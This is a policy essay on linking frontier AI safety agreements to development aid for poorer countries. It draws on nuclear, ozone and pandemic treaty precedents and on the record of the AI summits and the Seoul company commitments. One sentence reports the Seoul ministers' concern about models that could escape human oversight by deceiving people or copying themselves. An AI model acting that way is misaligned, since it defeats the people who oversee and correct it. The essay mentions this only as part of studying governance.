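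Linkage may also discourage free-riding. If a few countries prevent an engineered pandemic, the countries that ignored the rules benefit too, so each country has a reason to let others do the work. Economists who model environmental treaties call an agreement stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) reviews this research and cites a result by Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis that, under common assumptions about costs and benefits, a stable agreement has at most four members, however many countries there are. Economists have tried to enlarge these coalitions by linking the treaty to a benefit that only members receive. A development fund could be such a benefit, because it can exclude countries that don't sign.

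Four members would be far too few to stop climate change. For some of the work on frontier AI, they might be nearly enough.

### Problems for the strongest and problems for the weakest

The economist Scott Barrett distinguishes problems that one or a few strong countries can solve for everyone from problems that remain unsolved if even the weakest country fails to do its part. One country with a good enough missile could deflect an asteroid. Eradicating smallpox meant stopping the disease in every country, because a single remaining outbreak could have spread it again. According to the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), eradication may have been possible only because of a break in Sudan's long civil war. In the same volume, Barrett writes that inequality between countries makes public goods easier to supply.

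Frontier safety includes both kinds of problem. One capable government could develop a reliable test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, and then share it with everyone. Even that might not happen without an agreement, since each government would rather let another pay for the work.

Restraint in building and releasing models is harder, because one careless developer could cause a catastrophe however careful the others were. Every country with a frontier developer would have to take part, but there are few such countries. Tanner and colleagues note that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the largest AI clusters and China roughly 15%. Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the European Union's share of global AI computing power at 5%, which would leave about 5% for all other countries.

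A company can train a dangerous model with less than a tenth of the world's computing power, so computing power is only a rough guide to who can build one. The Paris Peace Forum memo, which seven research institutions in Europe and Canada developed, argues that middle powers could build competitive frontier models if they pooled their resources. It cites more than €20 billion of existing and planned European capacity, and notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. If these governments succeeded, they would depend less on foreign AI, but there would also be more countries whose restraint matters.

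Open-weight models spread capability much further. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best of them trailed the most capable models by about three months on average, and the gap at the end of 2026 is still a matter of months. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a pact that bound only companies from the United States and its allies might delay the spread of a dangerous ability by months but not prevent it. Defenders could still use the delay to repair software or stock up on medicines. To do more than that, the pact would have to include China.

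Once a dangerous model is public, nearly every government has to help prevent its misuse. This is the best reason for a wide membership, though many governments would need the kind of support the Group of 77 asked for. In the Task Force's volume, Heather Baser finds that most developing countries lack the capacity to negotiate over global public goods or carry out the resulting agreements. Donors could help build that capacity with or without a treaty.

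The few essential governments may not want the same agreement either. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that their incentives may be sensitive to the gap in AI capabilities between the leading state and its closest rival. A country far ahead could slow down and keep its lead, while its rival would be agreeing to stay behind. A development fund would do little to resolve this, because neither country would receive the money. However, Scholefield and colleagues note that sharing AI could increase the leading country's companies' share of the world market. If the fund bought American chips, Washington might count it as less of a cost.

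A change of belief could also make the package unnecessary. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that the governments signing a treaty would see AI as a danger comparable to nuclear war in the 1960s, partly because leading AI figures in both the United States and China have signed a statement to that effect. This is a generous assumption, since scientists and executives don't decide foreign policy. But a government that shared that view would have reason to accept safety rules without the package.

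### A small pact against a wide package

This table uses a rough calculation to compare a small pact, mainly between the United States and China, with a wide package that offers development money and attracts most of the world. The chances of success are invented. The small pact's coverage is the combined American and Chinese share of computing power, and the package's coverage is a guess at what nearly universal membership would cover.

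| | Chance that governments agree | Frontier capacity covered | Expected coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pact | 0.5 | 90% | 0.45 |
| Wide package | 0.3 | 98% | 0.294 |

The small pact does better because the package adds only eight percentage points of coverage and is much less likely to succeed. The package would do better if the small pact covered less than about 59% of frontier capacity (0.294 divided by 0.5), or if the package's own chance of success rose above about 46%.

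American membership matters most in this calculation. Without the United States, no agreement could cover more than about 25% of capacity, so even a package certain to succeed would score only 0.25. China matters less by this measure, since an agreement between the United States and the European Union, with the same even chance of success, would score 0.40. But this measure is misleading here, because it counts only computing power and leaves out open-weight models that people can run anywhere.

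The calculation also assumes that protection rises in proportion to coverage. If a single reckless developer could cause a catastrophe, the last tenth of capacity might matter more than the rest. More generally, because the package is 60% as likely to succeed as the small pact, it is the better choice if the pact would give less than 60% as much protection. Somebody who expects the next disaster to come from a modified open model in a third country could reasonably think the pact would protect that little, but somebody who worries mainly about the newest systems inside the largest laboratories probably would not. The argument for a wide agreement gets stronger as more countries become able to build or adapt dangerous models.

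Governments could also try both. If neither attempt affected the other, expected coverage would be about 0.61 whichever they tried first. The package would contribute 0.294, and the small pact would add 0.315 from the seven in ten cases where the package fails. The order would still matter, because a small pact would probably start working sooner, but the countries left out might resent it and ask for more later.

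Barrett's account of UN peacekeeping suggests that countries asked to contribute might want a vote in return. The permanent members of the Security Council largely decide which operations to support and pay most of the cost. The more they share the cost with other countries, the more pressure they face to change the voting rules or the Council's membership. A small AI pact whose members covered its costs might avoid this problem for a while. But if it needed dozens of other governments to inspect data centres or police open models, those governments would have good grounds for demanding a vote.

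A broader institution might also find it easier to hire, an advantage the sum leaves out. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which studies earlier security agreements that used benefit sharing to attract members, suggests that skilled technical staff may prefer a body with a positive purpose to one that only polices. An inspectorate that couldn't hire people who understand frontier models would be of little use, so this could matter as much as another few points of coverage.

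### The offers from China and the United States

The two leading powers have both already made offers to other governments. China's main offer is the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and ten African countries among the 29 that signed on 16 July 2026.

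That figure of 29 is already out of date. Eight more countries, including Viet Nam, Iran, Togo, Sudan and Tanzania, had signed by the end of the month, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Participants at the policy forum that Tanner and colleagues describe spoke of "few" African members, so they underestimated the organization's appeal in Africa. China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes China as the first of 38 founding members to approve it.

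The organization covers both access and safety. RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists its aims as including wider access to AI and the promotion of safe, ethical systems. Its functions include harmonising technical standards and supporting open-source AI. The day after the signing, President Xi Jinping announced benefits that China itself would provide, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026) sets out:

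- 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars for developing countries over five years;
- centres for applying AI, set up with six regional groupings, including the African Union and ASEAN;
- an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries.

If 130 developing countries shared the training places equally, each would get about eight a year. That is modest, though a weather warning could save lives. China is offering development help and discussing safety in the same organization, but the ministry did not say that a country had to accept any limit on frontier AI in return.

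China's open-weight models may be a bigger attraction than the organization. Participants at the forum suggested that China had done more for other countries' capacity by releasing these models than through diplomacy, though they saw signs that Chinese companies were becoming less open. They also said that some firms were turning to Chinese models where American ones were harder to get or too expensive. Open models make it harder to use access to AI as a reward for keeping safety rules, because a government that refused the bargain could still download a fairly good one. The reward would have to be something better, such as the newest systems, computing power or cash.

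Some researchers in China want a fuller package. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) calls for a UN-centred framework that deals with safety and inclusion together. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge lead the programme that produced the report. Its argument is partly practical, as it finds that differences in countries' development, capacity and priorities have obstructed cooperation.

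The American offer is Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of chips, minerals, energy and AI infrastructure. The Washington think tank ITIF (2026) reports that it grew from seven signatories in December 2025 to 25 by August 2026. Ten joined at a summit in June, including Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Germany, Kazakhstan and the EU, according to Tanner and colleagues. The initiative is mainly about trade and investment, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) describes the EU's decision to join as a way to strengthen supply chains and create opportunities for European business.

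Pax Silica doesn't have much money yet. In July the State Department advertised three grants of $1 million to $50 million each, at most $150 million in total. The plan is for a system that speeds up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports. Several forum participants couldn't see what the initiative had to offer without a public plan. They said that after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many members wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models. Because Washington can withdraw that access, governments have a strong incentive to stay on good terms with it, but they may also look for an alternative.

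The initiative has since moved a little closer to safety. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reports that ten countries, including India, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom, signed a November declaration against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. Keeping dangerous technology away from criminals would reduce catastrophic risk, although the declaration also serves the American aim of keeping it away from competitors. Far fewer countries signed it than belong to Pax Silica. Perhaps governments sign general statements about opportunity more readily than promises to guard technology, or perhaps Washington invited only some of them.

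Governments can join both groups. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the Chinese-led agreement three weeks later. A country that joins both can collect benefits from each side, and has little reason to accept demanding safety rules from either unless both powers insist on the same ones.

American resistance to "global governance" is the greatest obstacle to a universal package. The United States sent only working-level officials to the Geneva dialogue in July, and its speaker there talked about adoption and economic growth. The country resembles State C in the example, except that the agreement can't work without it. Even if other countries paid its share of the fund, it might not join, because it mainly objects to giving an international body authority over AI. A design that left enforcement to national governments would have a better chance of bringing it in.

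In July, participants at the forum doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific matters, such as how to respond to incidents with open-weight models. The two governments agreed that autumn on a channel for AI incidents, and they did so without a development package.

### One law for safety and public computing

California has already combined frontier AI safety rules with plans for wider access to computing power in one law. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns, and it provides for a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and smaller organisations.

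CalCompute doesn't seem to be what got the safety rules passed. SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, also included it, and Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024. The main change in SB 53 was to the safety rules. SB 1047 would have required developers to build in a way to shut their models down, and would have let the state's attorney general sue them over serious harm, while SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. Anthropic gave SB 1047 only qualified support but endorsed SB 53.

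CalCompute may still have helped hold the bill's supporters together. Early versions of SB 53 contained only the computing plan and the protections for employees, and Wiener added the main duties on developers in July 2025. People who cared about access to computing power therefore had a reason to support the bill before it became a frontier safety law. Economic Security California Action, a group that campaigns on economic inequality, co-sponsored both bills.

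The plan was also easy to accept because the law made CalCompute depend on a later funding decision and asked the consortium only for a proposal. In the three-state example, this is like a fund that costs State C almost nothing but doesn't guarantee State B anything. Coalitions are often held together this way, but it stops working once the supporters ask for the money.

New York did much the same things separately. It started Empire AI, a public computing consortium, in 2024, and its governor signed a frontier safety law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. So a state can have public computing and a safety law without combining them. California and New York have coordinated their definitions of AI incidents, according to Tanner and colleagues, even though only California's safety law includes public computing.

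A state legislature can also bundle measures with less risk of losing participants than diplomats can. Once a bill has a majority and the governor's signature, it binds everyone it covers. An AI company that disliked CalCompute still had to obey SB 53, but a government that dislikes a development fund can refuse to sign a treaty that includes one.

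## What happened when treaties traded control for aid

Since the 1960s, governments have nevertheless signed treaties that link controls to help for poorer countries in at least three fields: nuclear weapons, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and viruses that could start a pandemic. In each field the danger crosses borders and richer countries own most of the technology, so these treaties are the nearest precedents for offering access or money in return for following AI safety rules. None of them was an experiment, so it is hard to tell how many governments joined because of the help.

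### Nuclear technology for nuclear restraint

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognised their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear technology and committed members that already had the technology to helping others develop it. The five members with nuclear weapons also promised to pursue disarmament. Nearly every country has joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

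In the early decades of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the offer of technology was a weak reason to join because countries could get help without joining. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s, and India used plutonium from it in its first nuclear test in 1974. According to *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017), the United States did not require its customers to open all their nuclear facilities to inspectors until 1978. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, adopted the same rule in 1992 but exempted India from it in 2008.

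Security concerns better explain the treaty's wide membership. A government that gives up nuclear weapons usually wants its neighbours to do the same, and inspections make their promises more valuable. American allies also risked losing American protection. But nuclear trade did help to keep some governments in line once they depended on it. In the 1970s, Taiwan had a secret weapons programme and was building power reactors that ran on American fuel. At a meeting in 1977, most of the Taiwanese officials present said they had to accept American demands because the reactors would soon produce half of the island's electricity. Taiwan ended the weapons programme soon afterwards, though the United States was also threatening to reduce its military protection and aid.

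The bargain endangered the control task because a country can use some of the knowledge and equipment from civilian nuclear aid to build a bomb. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested this with data on more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. The pattern held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists. Fuhrmann added short histories of India and Pakistan, and concluded that no kind of nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

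A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to sign cooperation agreements, so some of the causation may run the other way. Signing is also a poor measure of help received. Miller points out that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but did not start building a power reactor in the period covered. Fuhrmann debated his article with four critics in a published exchange, *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). One of the critics, Matthew Kroenig, had focused his own research on a much smaller category of "sensitive" help, such as technology for enriching uranium.

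Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, whose 2014 study Miller cites, looked at the help the IAEA gives. This comes closer to testing the treaty's bargain, because the IAEA also runs the inspections. In 2010 it spent $114 million on 890 projects. Health, farming and safety took about half of the money, and less than 6% went to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes finding uranium and making reactor fuel. Brown and Kaplow counted each country's fuel-cycle projects from 1972 to 2000 and compared them with its weapons activity a year later. An average country had 0.7 fuel-cycle projects and a 0.14% chance of having a weapons programme in a given year. With 4.1 projects, all else equal, the chance was 0.75%. For a country in Iran's position in 2000, a similar increase in projects raised the chance by 12 percentage points. Once they took IAEA projects into account, the bilateral agreements Fuhrmann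 studied no longer made a significant difference.

The study also examined whether the fuel-cycle projects or the weapons programmes came first. Countries with more projects were more likely to start a weapons programme three years later, but this result was only marginally significant. The evidence that the projects kept existing weapons programmes going was weaker, and governments that already had such programmes may have asked for more projects. Few countries have ever tried to build a bomb, so a handful of cases could change any of these results.

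The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) spent about $400,000 on uranium prospecting in North Korea between 1987 and 1994. A former inspector told Brown and Kaplow that all the uranium in Pakistan's weapons programme came from sources that IAEA projects had helped to develop. Former officials also said that before 2005 the agency's inspections department reviewed aid projects only after they had been approved. One official marked several projects as risky and found that the reviewers had no plan for what to do next. The agency's staff had a mandate to spread nuclear technology as well as control it, and poorer member states, which received the aid, had pressed for more since the 1970s.

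Miller studied nuclear power programmes rather than agreements or aid projects. The study found little difference between countries with and without power programmes in how often they built a bomb, even though a programme gives a country trained engineers and reactors that produce plutonium, which should make a bomb easier to build.

| | With a nuclear power programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
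| Chance per year of starting a weapons programme (working reactors only) | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| The same, also counting reactors under construction | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programmes since 1954 that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| Years of weapons work in which the country faced US sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

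The percentages in the top two rows rest on very few events. The 0.17% is one weapons programme in 592 country-years, and the 0.51% is about four in 780. Miller allowed for wealth, industry and security threats in nine statistical models, and found no significant link between power programmes and seeking a bomb in any. Among the models that allowed for wealth and industry, the one least favourable to his argument gave countries with power programmes 40% higher odds of seeking a bomb, and countries with an industrial base roughly seven times higher odds. With so few cases, the models could easily miss a moderate effect, as Miller acknowledges.

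Miller uses the bottom two rows of the table to explain the result. Building reactors attracts foreign intelligence agencies and inspectors, who are then less likely to miss a weapons programme. It also makes sanctions more painful, because most reactors run on imported fuel. Sweden began its nuclear programme partly to keep the option of a bomb open. By the 1960s its cheapest way to generate electricity was with American fuel, which came with American inspections, and this helped persuade it to give up that option. But Miller chose cases that suit his argument, because Sweden, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were all friendly to the United States. India, Pakistan and South Africa built bombs while they had power programmes, and in each case sanctions were late, half-hearted or mixed up with other disputes.

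Miller accepts that cooperation agreements and IAEA projects may raise the odds of proliferation even though power programmes do not. A small project to train uranium geologists transfers skills that nobody can take back, attracts little attention, and could end with almost no loss to the country. A power station, by contrast, is visible from space and needs fuel every year or two. By this reasoning, it is safer to keep supplying a product than to teach a country to make it. The IAEA has acted on this idea with a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, which members can draw on if their normal supplies fail, so that they have less reason to enrich uranium themselves. Ho and colleagues mention this fuel bank as one model for a body that would spread access to advanced AI, but warn that AI's dual uses could limit what such a body could safely share.

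### Paying to protect the ozone layer

In 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. Richer countries agreed to halve their use by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year got ten extra years. China and India refused to join. They used few CFCs, but they had more than a third of the world's people, and both expected to make many refrigerators. They argued that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay for the more expensive substitutes.

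In London in June 1990, the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to create what became the Multilateral Fund. They gave it $160 million for its first three years and promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992.

The fund pays only the extra cost of complying with the treaty, so it helps a factory replace its equipment to make refrigerators without CFCs but doesn't pay to expand the factory. A committee of seven richer and seven poorer countries approves the projects, and if it has to vote, a decision needs a majority in both groups. The fund pays for larger deals in instalments, after auditors confirm that production or use has fallen. In 1999, for example, it agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to close their CFC production over the following decade.

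Richer countries have paid in more than $4 billion since 1991. Every country in the UN had ratified the protocol by 2009, and developing countries had officially ended nearly all their use of CFCs by 2010. The world has phased out about 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls. A UN-backed scientific assessment in 2022 projected that the ozone layer would recover to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over the Antarctic.

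The bargain slowed the control of CFCs somewhat, because developing countries could increase their use for a decade while richer ones cut theirs. Paying for compliance also did not guarantee it. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one major CFC had been rising since about 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. Scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities tightened enforcement, and emissions fell again. The treaty's members learned of the cheating from air measurements, which did not depend on what governments reported.

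Scott Barrett gives much of the credit for the Montreal Protocol's wide membership to its trade restrictions. From 1990, members stopped importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and they later stopped selling CFCs to them and buying products that contained the chemicals. The more countries joined, the more an outsider lost by staying out. The threat was believable because members had their own reason to carry it out, which was to keep CFC factories from moving to countries that had not signed. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett treats the aid as necessary too, but mainly because it made the treaty worth joining for poorer countries, and so made threatening them with the restrictions fair.

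South Korea fits his argument well. Its companies sold cars and appliances to treaty members, and it joined in 1992 and later agreed not to ask the fund for money. China and India are harder cases. Both had large home markets and could make their own CFCs, so they had less to fear from losing trade. Both said openly that they were waiting for money, and both joined within two years of being promised it. But the trade restrictions were tightening over the same two years, so the dates alone aren't enough to tell whether money or trade pressure brought them in. Trade probably mattered most for exporters and money for China and India, and neither alone would have brought in everyone.

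The agreement was also unusually cheap. Chemical companies were already developing substitutes, and only a few countries made most of the world's CFCs. Barrett uses an American government estimate that cutting CFCs, even alone, would bring the United States about $1.4 trillion in benefits and cost it $21 billion. With that much to gain, the country could easily afford its share of a $240 million fund. It still resisted the fund until shortly before the London meeting because it feared setting a precedent for much larger payments on climate change. The final text therefore stated that the fund would not prejudge arrangements for other environmental problems. AI negotiators can expect the same worry from any government they ask to pay.

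### Flu viruses for vaccines

Since 1952, laboratories around the world have sent influenza viruses to a network that WHO coordinates. Scientists use them to track how the virus changes and choose the strains for each season's vaccine. The system had no rules about what countries would get in return for their viruses. By 2007, more people had died of H5N1 bird flu in Indonesia than in any other country. Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, learned that an Australian company was using an Indonesian virus to develop a vaccine that Indonesia might not be able to afford. She stopped sending samples and claimed that a country owns the viruses found on its territory.

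This immediately set back efforts to control the disease, because specialists abroad could no longer properly check whether the virus in Indonesia, the worst-affected country, was becoming better at infecting people or resisting drugs. Critics called the policy reckless, but Indonesia's complaint was reasonable, and the 2009 swine flu pandemic strengthened it. Richer countries had reserved most of the early vaccine, and WHO eventually delivered about 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, often after the worst of the pandemic had passed.

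After four years of talks, the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. Countries promised to share flu viruses with pandemic potential quickly through the WHO network. A vaccine company that wants samples signs a contract with WHO and picks at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10% of the vaccine it makes in a pandemic or reserving at least 10% for WHO at an affordable price. Companies that use the network also pay a total of about $28 million a year, which WHO spends mostly on laboratories and preparedness in poorer countries.

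The framework is not legally binding on governments, but WHO has signed binding contracts with more than a dozen manufacturers, which have promised it several hundred million doses in a future flu pandemic. No flu pandemic has happened since 2011, so nobody knows whether those companies, or the governments of the countries where they have factories, would let the vaccine leave. But the annual payments have worked, and they fund surveillance that helps everyone.

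The exchange of samples for vaccines may have succeeded because flu, unlike most pathogens, changes so fast that companies constantly need new viruses, and the WHO network was the established place to get them. Indonesia could not have won much from a company that needed a virus only once. Flu vaccine is also a regular business with few large producers, who had a reason to stay on good terms with the network.

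The framework also has an increasingly important gap. It covers physical samples of a virus but does not clearly cover the virus's genetic sequence, which scientists can send as a computer file. In January 2020, Chinese scientists published the sequence of the new coronavirus, and Moderna used it to design a vaccine within days. The company did not need a sample from China and owed nobody anything for the sequence.

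### A pandemic treaty waiting for its annex

Poorer countries brought their grievances over Covid-19 to the talks on a pandemic treaty. They had waited months for vaccines while richer countries bought enough for several doses a person. When scientists in southern Africa reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, other governments responded with travel bans. The treaty talks began soon afterwards, and the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding and as the world's first pandemic agreement.

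The WHO Pandemic Agreement doesn't bind anyone yet. Member states could not agree on how to exchange pathogens for benefits, so they wrote an outline into the agreement and left the details for an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS). Under the outline, participating companies would aim to give WHO quick access to 20% of the vaccines, drugs and tests they make during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. Governments cannot sign the agreement until the World Health Assembly adopts the annex, and 60 of them must then ratify it. Until then, its provisions on other subjects, such as supply chains and research, have no legal force either.

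The annex was due in May 2026, but on 22 May the Assembly gave the negotiators another year (Buder 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). That July, the Africa Group and the European Union proposed rival models. Both include a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO, existing genetic sequence databases, and binding contracts with the companies that use them. They differ over where to keep samples and data, who may pass them on and on what conditions, and when a company's obligations begin.

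Governments also disagree about the form of the contracts. Some want complete standard contracts inside the annex, and more than 80 states, many of them African, had put forward drafts by December 2025. The alternative is an annex that sets minimum terms and leaves WHO to negotiate with each manufacturer. The choice determines who bears the risk of a bad deal. With full contracts in the annex, poorer countries would know what they will get before they promise to share pathogens, whereas if WHO negotiates afterwards, they have to commit first and trust that the companies will sign.

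The September talks turned to a more basic question, how to define a "pathogen with pandemic potential". According to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, the open points included whether to list such pathogens and whether to leave out influenza, which already has its own framework. The session ended without consensus, though delegates said their positions were getting closer. Some saw no reason to rush, given the stakes.

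The ninth round since July 2025 ended in Geneva on 13 November 2026, also without an agreement. Tovar da Silva Nunes, the Brazilian ambassador, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026), though governments had described earlier rounds as constructive too. Negotiators will meet again in January, February and March. In WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), governments reaffirmed that they want the text ready for the Assembly in May 2027, a year later than planned.

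Some critics think the negotiators are wrong to tie benefits to pathogen access. James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns for cheaper medicines, sent them a briefing note before the September round. Love (2026) argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* that withholding pathogens gives poorer countries little reliable leverage, because companies can often get the same pathogen or its sequence elsewhere. He adds that proving a company used a particular sample may be impractical, and that limits on sharing data slow vaccine research. He would have governments enforce benefit sharing when they authorise a product for sale, since a manufacturer can't avoid that step.

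This would be easier to police, but it would move the leverage from the countries where outbreaks begin to the countries with the largest drug markets. Those are mostly the richer countries that bought up the vaccines in 2021, so poorer countries would have to trust them to use that leverage. The United States, which has the largest market and several of the largest vaccine makers, left WHO in January 2026. Both the proposal, which depends on market approval, and the annex would be much weaker without the United States.

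### What distinguished the bargains that lasted

The most important difference between the ozone treaty and the pandemic treaty may be the order of events. The governments at Montreal also put off the question of money, but their controls started anyway. By the time China and India were bargaining over the fund, staying out was getting more expensive each year. The Pandemic Agreement's controls can't start until governments have settled the terms of the exchange, so any large group of countries can hold up the whole treaty by refusing the annex. Poorer countries have good reason to insist on this order, since they remember promises from 2020 that nobody kept and would lose most of their bargaining power if they agreed to share pathogens first. Governments that want issue linkage in an AI treaty will face the same choice. The ozone case suggests a compromise in which the controls start early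 but poorer countries' obligations begin only when the money does. Governments acknowledged in the ozone protocol that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on the financial help they received.

It also helped that both sides could calculate the price. Engineers can estimate what it costs to convert a refrigerator factory, and auditors can check that the old equipment is gone. The flu framework has a fixed annual payment and a short list of commitments. In the PABS talks, by contrast, governments are trying to agree on how large a share of products not yet invented to exchange for access to unknown pathogens. For AI, it would be easy to calculate the salaries of model testers or the budget of an office that collects incident reports. "Fair access to AI" would be hard to price, and a fund that promised it would probably lead to the same kind of argument as PABS.

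Each side also needs to control what it is offering. The fund could hold back the next instalment, and a supplier of reactor fuel can stop deliveries, but nobody can take back a training course in uranium geology. Pathogens, like open-weight AI models, give a government little leverage because the other side can get them elsewhere. Withholding reports of AI accidents would also give it little leverage, because people in other countries might be using the same model and reporting the same faults.

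Aid should also not add to the danger. Money for CFC-free refrigerators posed no risk to the ozone layer, but some nuclear assistance may have contributed to the weapons proliferation it was meant to prevent. Sharing the weights of a very capable AI model would be closer to the nuclear case.

All of these features matter less if the richer countries don't want the controls badly enough to pay for them. The United States had strong reasons of its own to protect the ozone layer and stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and it paid or pressured other countries for decades. Its departure from WHO has left the pandemic negotiators without the government that could do most to sustain a bargain.

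## Whether a broad agenda weakens the safety task

Opponents of bundling worry that a broad agreement would be hard to reach. They also worry that, even if it attracted every country it needed, the people running it might spend their time on training courses and data centres while work on preventing catastrophe stalled.

### What counts as mission creep

Mission creep happens when an institution takes on tasks beyond its original purpose and serves that purpose less well as a result. A longer agenda is not mission creep if the original work goes on as before. The smallpox teams, for example, also asked villagers about clean water and still eradicated smallpox. A critic has to show that a body did less of what governments set it up to do, and that the added tasks caused the decline by using up staff, money, leaders' attention or bargaining power. The cause is harder to show. When WHO folded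 malaria work into general services, for example, the campaign was already failing.

The AI summit series is the best test so far, because Britain started it to deal with frontier safety and later hosts widened its agenda. Summits mostly produce promises, and outsiders can check a promise most easily if it names who has to act and by when. Counting such promises is a crude measure, since some are trivial and even a vague declaration can change a minister's mind, but it applies the same standard to all four summits.

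| Summit | Scope of the final texts | Signatories | Commitments that name an actor and a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Mainly frontier risk, with short passages on development | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined later | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU. Companies: 16, later 20 | Companies to publish safety frameworks by the next summit; ministers hoped to have proposals on risk thresholds by then |
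| Paris, February 2025 | Six priorities, starting with access to AI; one short paragraph on trust and safety | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, without the US or UK | None |
| Delhi, February 2026 | Seven "pillars", one of them on secure and trusted AI | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the US, UK and China | None |

The first AI safety summit had a broader agenda than its reputation suggests. According to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories agreed to study the risks of frontier models and build policies to address them. They also welcomed policies that would help developing countries build AI capacity, but they set no deadlines.

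The Seoul summit had a wider agenda and produced more. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three government texts. Leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", and ministers gave each a chapter. The ministers also wrote the most specific description of catastrophic risk in any of the summits' government texts, expressing concern about models that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons and models that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves.

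The companies' promise was firmer, and it covered only frontier models. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework by the French summit, setting out the thresholds above which it would treat risks as intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. Seoul therefore combined the subjects at one event but kept the main safety commitment in its own document, much like the two-track model that Velasco and colleagues later proposed.

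In Paris, governments launched a platform for AI in the public interest and planned a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. The full statement (Office of the Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) commends the earlier summits and notes the companies' commitments, but it does not record which companies had met the deadline that fell that week or include the ministers' proposals on thresholds.

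The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) is weaker still. Its signatories mostly "take note" of charters, platforms and playbooks. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and does not contain the word "risk".

The summits clearly produced less on safety after 2024. But neither the narrowest summit nor the two broadest made any dated promises, and the only one that did had three subjects on its agenda. The figures therefore don't show that a broad agenda harms safety work.

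### How far companies kept the Seoul commitments

Four more companies, including Nvidia and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI, joined the commitments just before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to 20. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline for the original signatories, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

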